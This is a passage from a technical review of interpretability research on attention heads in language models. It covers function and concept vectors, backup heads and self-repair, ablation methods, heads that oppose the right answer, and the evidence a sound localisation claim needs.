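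$$\frac{\lVert f\rVert^2}{\lVert f\rVert^2+\lVert c\rVert^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert f\rVert^2+\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

If the format part is three times as long as the relation part, these similarities are 0.9 and 0.1. The vectors for antonyms would look nearly orthogonal across formats even though they contained the same relation part. This simplified model fits the reported pattern and would explain how a head's output from multiple-choice prompts can raise the probability of the right open-ended answer by 0.23. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would be a better test. For now, the safest conclusion is that the formats share some carrier heads, but most of those heads' output depends on the format.

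### Heads that encode the concept more consistently

Other heads vary less with format. Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the heads that represented each relation most consistently, and called the sum a concept vector. To compare it with a function vector, they used prompts with three examples of antonyms, then two of translation into French, then a query. Without an added vector, the models tended to translate. The researchers then added a vector for antonyms and checked which words became more likely.

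For the query "salty", Llama-3.1-70B originally gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows the tokens that gained most, in percentage points.

| Vector taken from | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

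The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms ("su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*). The function vector from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector pushed it towards "sweet" every time. In a separate test with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, so they don't seem to specify a language.

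This example is somewhat favorable because Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the strength of the vectors and the number of heads. In general, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched. They did almost nothing in prompts without examples, and patching never identified their heads. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to start the task.

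The heads that represent a concept most consistently mostly differ from those that affect the answer most. Searching for heads that encode "antonym" would find a core that generalises well across prompt formats, but that core could be a poor guide to which heads are needed to produce the answer.

### How much of the core depends on examples

In OPT-66B, the importance ranking of heads with no examples in the prompt agrees with the one-example ranking almost as well as the one-example ranking agrees with the five-example ranking. The reported correlations may be too low, but the same error would presumably affect both. Heads can't use examples when the prompt has none, so much of the shared core probably does work that any prompt requires, such as reading the question, keeping track of names and relating a passage to an answer.

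OPT-66B also had little opportunity to learn from examples in these tests. Five examples raised its average accuracy by only two points. By comparison, ten examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by 67 points on the word tasks used to test SITE, the method that learns which heads to overwrite.

One likely reason for the difference is how the tests score answers. In most of the OPT-66B tests, the researchers compared the probabilities of a few given answers, so the model couldn't give any other answer. Bansal and colleagues cite a finding by Min and colleagues (2022) that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, and that the labels in the examples needn't be correct. A test that supplies the possible answers already provides part of this help.

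Recognition matters much more when models can answer freely. Yang and colleagues found that models did badly at classification without examples mainly because they didn't answer with one of the labels. Adding the summed output of the recognition heads brought Llama-3-8B close to its normal accuracy with examples, while the learning heads' output helped less. The learning heads' output worked better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review of up to 30 words. Which heads matter most for using examples may therefore depend on whether the task has a fixed set of answers.

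High agreement between rankings with and without examples doesn't rule out a role in in-context learning, though. A prompt without examples still conveys a task, through an instruction or the form of the question, and the same head might carry this information from either source. To separate the two roles, we can measure how much a head contributes to the *benefit* of examples. If $A_n$ is accuracy with $n$ examples and $A_n^{-h}$ is accuracy after removing head $h$, that contribution is

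$$\Delta_h = (A_n-A_0) - (A_n^{-h}-A_0^{-h}).$$

Suppose examples raise accuracy from 50% to 70%. If removing a head lowers these figures to 40% and 60%, the head matters, but $\Delta_h$ is zero because examples still add 20 points. If the figures become 50% and 55%, $\Delta_h$ is 15 points, and the head specifically helps the model use examples. Crosbie and Shutova made this kind of comparison for groups of induction heads, but nobody has done so for the core of OPT-66B.

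### How several examples combine

For function-vector heads, there is more direct evidence about the number of examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how the separate examples in a prompt contribute to its function vector. They blocked attention so that the final token could read only one example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. After repeating this for each example, they tried to reconstruct the function vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

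$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on an example's position and are the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2-2B, the reconstruction and the real vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding the reconstruction to prompts without examples restored most of the accuracy that the real vector restored. The main tests used three, five and ten examples, and a smaller check on two tasks gave similar results with 20.

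This result is not trivial, even though a head's output is always a weighted sum over tokens. The attention weights normally depend on everything else in the prompt, so removing the other examples could have changed them unpredictably. A more serious concern is that examples of the same relation probably produce similar vectors, and if the vectors were identical, any weights that added up to one would give a perfect fit. Wang and colleagues partly address this by repeating the fit with deliberately mismatched vectors, which worked less well.

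The examples in a prompt affect how much attention each one receives. Wang and colleagues showed this using prompts with ten examples, three of them unambiguous. In a past-tense task, "let → let" is ambiguous because it could mean either "give the past tense" or "copy the word", while "make → made" rules out copying. When the examples couldn't exchange information, the function-vector heads gave the three unambiguous ones 32% of the attention they paid to examples, which is about an equal share. This rose to 61% when the examples could exchange information.

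Earlier layers thus seem to help the function-vector heads find the most informative examples. Exchanging information could also improve the vector by changing what the heads read from each example, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. Let $F(a,b)$ be the accuracy that the function vector produces in prompts without examples. Here $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys, which determine attention, come from a run in which examples could exchange information, and 0 if they don't. The value of $b$ does the same for the values, which determine what the heads read. The contribution of attention is then

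$$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \tfrac12\bigl[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\bigr],$$

which averages the effect of improving attention before and after improving the values. Across Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, this contribution was usually larger and more consistently positive than that of the values.

These results suggest that extra examples mostly change the mixture of information passing through function-vector heads. They don't show that prompts with three and ten examples depend on the same heads, because Wang and colleagues chose one set of heads in advance and studied only those. The set was also fairly large (20 of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B), and all the tasks had short, fixed answers. If the result holds more widely, the number of examples could affect a model's answers considerably while hardly changing which heads are important.

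### Why OPT-66B and SITE seem to disagree

The OPT-66B study provides the main evidence for a general core, and SITE provides one of the main arguments for task-specific heads. The two differ in almost every way that could affect the answer.

| | OPT-66B study | SITE |
|---|---|---|
| A head is selected if | Its output affects the loss, at any token | Replacing its output at the last token with the task's average helps |
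| Tasks | 14 language tests, mostly with given answers | 57 short tasks with free answers |
| Heads selected per task | Top 30% in the overlap counts | About 50% |
| Main test of sharing | Do the lists contain the same heads? | Does one task's selection work for another? |

The gradient score includes heads that process the question or ordinary English, and most of the 14 tests need those heads. SITE tends to leave out heads that carry the query. Both studies could therefore be right if a model has a large common set of heads that process text and a varying set of places where task information is useful.

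The choice of tasks also widens the difference between the results. SITE's worst transfers were often between tasks that look alike but need different answers, and the OPT-66B experiments included no such pairs. Both results are harder to interpret because the selected sets are so large that even unrelated selections would share many heads.

The two studies' conclusions differ mainly in emphasis. Both sets of results fit a large group of important heads shared across tasks and a smaller group that changes with the task. In OPT-66B, ReCoRD's top heads were not enough for COPA, despite the large overlap between the two tasks' important heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, using one SITE selection for all 57 tasks gave about four-fifths of the gain from selecting separately for each task.

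To measure how large each part is, researchers would need to apply both scores to the same model and tasks. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good choice because it has only 1,024 heads and SITE results already exist for it. Researchers could take ten tasks from each study and run each task with free answers and with given options, using zero and ten examples in each format. For each version, they would select the top 2% of heads by gradient score, by SITE weight and by the damage from removing each head alone. Repeating the selection on separate prompts would show how much two lists for the same task overlap, which sets an upper limit on the overlap to expect between different tasks.

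The decisive step would be to remove the heads selected for task $A$ and measure the loss on task $B$. Let $D_B(A)$ be that loss, $D_B(B)$ the loss from removing $B$'s own heads, chosen on separate prompts, and $D_B(\text{random})$ the loss from removing random heads from the same layers. The transfer from $A$ to $B$ is

$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{D_B(A)-D_B(\text{random})}{D_B(B)-D_B(\text{random})}.$$

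If removing $B$'s own heads costs 30 points, removing $A$'s costs 20 and removing random heads costs 5, the transfer is 15/25, or 0.6.

A shared core for in-context learning would give transfer values near 1 even between unrelated tasks, and removing it would reduce the benefit of examples. If the core serves general prompt processing, transfer would also be near 1, but removing the core would hurt performance about as much without examples as with them. Task-specific heads would give high transfer values only between similar tasks. If the two scores gave different values on the same tasks, the studies would disagree largely because they select heads differently. If both scores gave similar values, but lower ones for the SITE tasks, the choice of tasks would be the better explanation.

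## What removing heads shows about how a function is distributed

The proposed transfer test measures what a model loses when certain heads are removed, and most of the evidence for a shared core also comes from removing heads. Such losses don't show that an ability is located in the heads whose removal destroys it, and a model may still use a head that it can do without.

### Heads that can replace each other

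Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough for prompts like the ducks one. The model completes 80% of these prompts correctly with both heads or just one, and 30% with neither. Each head has an importance score of zero because removing it alone changes nothing, although removing both lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points.

If $D_A$ is the loss from removing A alone and $D_{AB}$ the loss from removing both, the interaction between the heads is

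$$I_{AB} = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B.$$

The interaction between two heads is the loss from removing both minus the losses from removing each one alone. Suppose either head is enough by itself, so that removing one has no effect but removing both lowers performance by 50 points. The interaction is then 50 − 0 − 0 = 50. If the model needs both heads, removing one lowers performance by 50 points and so does removing both, which makes the interaction 50 − 50 − 50 = −50. The separate losses then add up to twice the actual loss. Single-head scores therefore can't be treated as shares of an ability.

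In a well-studied task, GPT-2 small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads help write that name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 logits, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

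To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much a head's removal matters once the main heads are gone, and subtract how much it matters in the intact model. In the example above, B would score 50 − 0 = 50, while an irrelevant head would score zero. Given one of the eight backups and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method they tested that uses only the intact model does so 67% of the time.

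They also prove that a fully dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head in the intact model. The gradient scores for OPT-66B, and any map made by removing one head at a time, can therefore miss such backups. The new method is also limited, because the main heads must be identified in advance.

There is less evidence of backups for in-context learning. *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, an informal forum post, describes a test on Llama-3-8B with pairs of numbers such as (28, 59) and (86, 175), where the second number is twice the first plus three. The author removed all the heads in layers 10 and 11, then those in layer 13, then those in layer 15. The model still gave the right answer, and after each of the first two removals, heads a few layers later became much more active. The post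 covers only one task and gives no accuracy figures, but the results suggest that even whole layers of heads may be replaceable.

### How much of the damage later layers repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and recompute the later layers.

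In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of information. At the middle layers, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late FFNs that normally lower the logit of the preferred word, and lowered it less when the replaced attention layer no longer raised it.

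McGrath and colleagues also report that their measure explains 92% of the variation in the response at layer 23 of 32, which is not the share of the loss that the model recovers. Their results cover one model, one kind of prompt and whole attention layers, so they don't show how well the model would repair the loss of a single head.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so we can't correct ablation scores by scaling them all up by a typical rate of repair.

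Part of this repair doesn't come from any head or FFN. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything else in the stream counts for more. If no head or FFN responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

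where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.3 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.306, or almost nothing. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

They also observe anecdotally that later components don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads. If later components do repair the loss of function-vector heads, ablation would understate how much those heads matter relative to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, and the true difference would then be larger than they measured.

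### Standing opposition and backup heads

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "self-repair" mostly reflects opposition already present in the intact model, not a reaction to damage as the term suggests. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no backup has taken over.

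To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually varied the strength of these neurons' signal, $\lambda$, between 1 (normal) and −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured how later units $r$ responded. These units were single neurons or parts of heads and FFNs.

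A dormant backup should contribute nothing until the signal becomes weak, then switch on. Instead, the contributions followed roughly straight lines:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning those units worked against the signal. On the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

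This kind of opposition seems common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Self-repair also occurs in GPT-2, one of the two families without this pattern, so reversal by the next layer can't be its only cause.

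The difference matters for interpreting a low ablation score. If a later component always cancels 70% of a head's output, the head's net contribution is small and the score is accurate. If a dormant backup takes over when the head is removed, the score understates the head's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues make a good case for constant cancellation in their true/false task, but their experiments cover one type of answer and mostly neurons, so they don't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

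Both kinds of response may also depend on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the name task on six Pythia models. They split the loss from removing heads into

$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

where $H$ is the fall in the model's preference for the right name and $D$ is what the removed heads had contributed directly. $R$ is the relief from heads that normally suppress the right name, $B$ is the extra contribution from all other heads and FFNs, and $N$ is the effect of rescaling.

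When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits, the three responses in the 410-million-parameter model added up to about 0.55, so it ended up slightly better than before the removal. The 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 of the 0.5. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally took away about 25% of the margin in the small model but only about 5% in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to release.

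The Carnegie Mellon researchers concluded that abilities are more localised in larger models because removing five heads tends to do more damage there. The same pattern could also appear if abilities were no more localised in larger models, but those models compensated less for the missing heads. It isn't clear how general the trend is, though, because the 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect* still made up for 70% of the loss at its middle layers.

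### Necessary heads and sufficient heads

Self-repair can't explain why removing a head does great damage, but the damage doesn't show that the ability is located in that head. The two main arithmetic heads of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, seem only to fetch the numbers. The calculation needs those numbers wherever it takes place, so it fails when the heads are removed.

To test whether a set of heads is sufficient, we keep them and remove the others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports preliminary experiments in which models performed poorly with only the task-specific heads, but gives no figures. It concludes that these heads are necessary but don't form a self-contained circuit.

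The conclusion is reasonable, but the test was bound to fail. Removing most of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B would almost certainly remove universal heads too, and there are two universal heads whose loss, even individually, is enough to destroy the model's ability to do mathematics. The model could therefore fail this test even if five heads did everything specific to arithmetic. A fairer test would also keep the universal heads and replace the rest with their average outputs.

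Pruning OPT-66B comes closer to testing sufficiency, because it shows what the model can do with the remaining 40% of its heads. Function vectors are sufficient in a weaker sense, because adding one can start a task only in a model whose other components all work. Anyone who claims that some heads are "enough" for a task therefore has to specify what else the model kept.

### What to put in place of a head's output

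Zero ablation can also do damage simply because later layers weren't trained with zeros in place of a head's output. Rushing and Nanda measured one such disturbance, a drop in the norm of the residual stream, by ablating a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with zeros reduced the norm on all of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output did so on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text did so on 90.66%. Zeroing another head in that layer could raise the logit of the correct token even though the head had been promoting that token.

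Mean ablation avoids much of this problem because it keeps the constant part of the head's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the outputs of the five heads found with GSM8K with their means lowered the plain arithmetic score by 55.4 points, not much less than setting them to zero did. The average on general benchmarks still fell by only 1.0. Unusual inputs are therefore unlikely to explain the main result for mathematics.

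But an average output isn't always neutral for a particular prompt. Ahmad and colleagues make this precise by treating every ablation as a setting of $\lambda$. Take a true statement and its false counterpart. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a unit's activations on the two, and $\Delta$ its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the one being tested. Replacing the activation with $v$ sets the signal strength to

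$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so $m$ is 2. Replacing the activation with 2 gives $\lambda = 0$, which removes the signal. Replacing it with zero gives $\lambda = -2$ on the true statement, which reverses and doubles the signal, and $\lambda = 2$ on the false statement, which doubles the signal without reversing it.

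For another pair of statements, the activations are 2.6 and 2.4. Replacing the neuron's activation with the same average of 2 gives $\lambda = -5$ on the true statement, which is five times the normal signal in the wrong direction. Mean ablation can thus be neutral over a dataset but far from neutral on single prompts, especially those where the signal was weak.

### Heads that push against the right answer

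A head with a large effect on the answer may be pushing it in the wrong direction. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* tests this in three Pythia models with prompts that label pairs of numbers A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is above 7". After four examples, the model has to label a fifth pair. The study selects heads that respond to the examples' labels and calls those that support the correct label "writers" and those that oppose it "cancellers".

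The study then removes each group on new prompts and measures the change in the log-odds of the correct label, in nats. The first two rows below are for Pythia-410M, with rules about which numbers are large or equal. The other rows are for Pythia-1B, with rules about whether the sum is divisible by some number.

| Model and ablation | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
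| Pythia-410M, zeros | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, means | −0.34 | +0.29 | −0.17 |
| Pythia-1B, zeros | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Pythia-1B, means | −0.40 | +0.26 | −0.25 |

In the first row, removing the eight writers multiplies the typical odds of the right label by about 0.78, and removing the six cancellers multiplies them by 1.34. Anyone who removed all 14 heads together would see no average effect and might conclude that the model doesn't use them. The exact cancellation depends on the removal method, since replacing the heads' outputs with their means gives a joint effect of −0.17. Near-complete cancellation is also unusual. In the other five settings, replacing both groups' outputs with zeros lowered the log-odds by 0.13 to 0.78 nats.

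Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings, but some of this gain could come from the models giving the more common label more often instead of using the examples better. The intact models scored only 55% to 61%. If the study drew its numbers and rules evenly, always giving the more common label would score about 61% on the first family of rules and 71% on the second.

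The same head can also act as a canceller on one task and support the right answer on another. In Pythia-410M, removing the cancellers found with the first family of rules lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56 on antonym prompts, so they supported the answer there. On prompts about capital cities, they still opposed it.

These results are a problem for scores that use absolute values, because the same ranking method picked out mostly opposing heads for one family of rules and mostly supporting heads for the other. When the study ranked heads by the size of their mean-ablation effect, ignoring sign, the top 20 for the first family included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers, counted across the three models. For the second family, the top 20 included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

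The gradient scores for OPT-66B also don't distinguish heads that help from heads that interfere. A head in the top 30% for both ReCoRD and COPA could help with one and interfere with the other, and the overlap count would still include it in the shared core. The patching score for function-vector heads keeps its sign, so it tends to rank writers higher, but a list of its top heads doesn't show what opposes them.

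### Heads a model does better without

Removing a few heads may improve even a model's best-known abilities. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for up to three heads whose removal raises a model's score on a given task. Using one set of questions, they tested the removal of each head in turn, took the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every combination of up to three of those. They then tested the best combination on new questions. The table shows the gain on the new questions in percentage points.

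| Model (3 billion parameters) | Arithmetic | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

SmolLM3's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, a net gain of 131 correct answers out of 1,000. Because the researchers chose the heads on other questions, the gain doesn't come simply from picking the luckiest of many combinations. Some other improvements are small enough that chance could account for much of them, such as Qwen's gain of 14 questions out of 1,000 on arithmetic.

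It may seem odd that training would leave such heads in place. Nguyen and colleagues show how it could happen with a small attention model that has three heads and learns two tasks at once. The inputs $U$, $V$ and $W$ are each 1 or −1, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed positive numbers:

- In task A, the model sees $U$ and $V$ and should output $bV$.
- In task B, it sees $U$ and $W$ and should output $aU + cW$.

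Task A requires the model to ignore $U$, while task B requires it to multiply $U$ by $a$. This model must use the same weight on $U$ for both tasks, so the best compromise is $a/2$. If $a$ is 2, the weight is 1, and the model has an average squared error of 1 on each task.

Many ways of dividing the function among the heads would give this result. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when training starts from very small random weights, nearly all the weight for each input ends up in a single head. Roughly, this is because each head's contribution is a product of several weights, so a head that starts slightly ahead learns faster and supplies the weight the input requires before the others catch up. Each input is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, so the probability that the head handling $U$ handles neither $V$ nor $W$ is $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$.

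In that case, removing the head reduces the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. Task A improves without the head even though the trained weights already give the lowest possible combined error.

The conflict arises only if the model cannot treat $U$ differently in the two tasks, even though the input shows which task it is. A large language model can usually distinguish arithmetic from other text and adjust, which reduces the need for a compromise between tasks. Nguyen and colleagues say that their proof offers one possible mechanism and doesn't identify the cause of the gains in real models. The theory can be tested, because it predicts that the heads whose removal helps SmolLM3 with arithmetic should be useful for something else.

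### Locating an ability and editing it

People often want to locate an ability so that they can change it. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, can indicate which layers matter for a language model's recall of a fact. But Nguyen and colleagues point to a warning from Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that causal tracing did not identify the best FFN layers to edit when changing that fact.

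Patching or ablating a head shows what happens when we restore or disrupt its current output, but not what would happen if we retrained it to do something new. For example, retraining the heads that fetch numbers in Llama-3.1-8B may do little to improve its arithmetic if most of its mistakes occur in the calculation that follows.

But the result doesn't undermine every use of a head map. Hase and colleagues studied changing stored facts in FFNs, whereas head studies often remove heads to weaken an ability. In that case, the ablation is itself the edit, so its measured effect is direct evidence of what the edit does. The effect may not last if training continues, though. When Voita and colleagues pruned a translation model during training, the remaining heads took over some of the lost functions.

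### The case for localisation

Head maps are still useful despite these problems. Redundancy and self-repair mainly cast doubt on low scores, because they hide heads that matter. They give little reason to dismiss a head whose removal lowers performance by 30 points. Rushing and Nanda add that a few heads tend to matter far more than the rest, so these should stand out even if later components repair much of the damage.

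Testing heads on new tasks or datasets helps rule out results that are due to chance or a particular wording. Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector heads and the mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B both passed such tests. Two of the top five mathematics heads found with word problems also ranked in the top five with plain arithmetic.

Removing random heads tests whether losing any few heads would do as much harm. The Carnegie Mellon researchers removed five random heads from the same model, and its scores on plain arithmetic and the two programming tests changed by less than three points on average. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control, searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name-mover heads in depth, in damage to the task and in how much their removal changed the model's output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, which respond to the loss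 of particular heads rather than to damage in general. With these sets removed, the method ranked a backup above another head only 40% of the time, worse than chance.

Agreement between different methods is perhaps the most convincing evidence. Nikankin and colleagues had already assigned roles in Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic to three heads, and the Carnegie Mellon search found two of them. Five heads drawn at random from the model's 1,024 would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of including at least two of those three.

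### What a sound claim must report

Researchers who identify important heads should specify the model, the prompts, the number of examples and what replaced the heads' outputs, because any of these can change the list of important heads. They should also report how much the list changes when they repeat the search on new prompts. The other evidence they need depends on what they claim about the heads.

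| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't use this head | Little loss without it, even when heads that could replace it are missing too |
| The model needs these heads for the task | A much larger loss on new prompts than from random heads in the same layers, with both zeros and means |
| The heads are specific to the task | Small losses on other tasks, including some with the same answer format |
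| The heads help the model learn from examples | A larger loss with examples in the prompt than without them |
| The heads are sufficient for the task | Good performance when the other heads, apart from the universal ones, give only their average outputs |
| The heads support the right answer | The direction of their effect, measured separately for each task |
| These heads are the best place to edit | Better results than from the same edit elsewhere in the model |

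The five mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B meet most of the criteria for being necessary for arithmetic, although the random heads used for comparison did not come from the same layers. There is much less evidence that the five heads are sufficient for arithmetic, or that retraining them would be a good way to improve the model's arithmetic.
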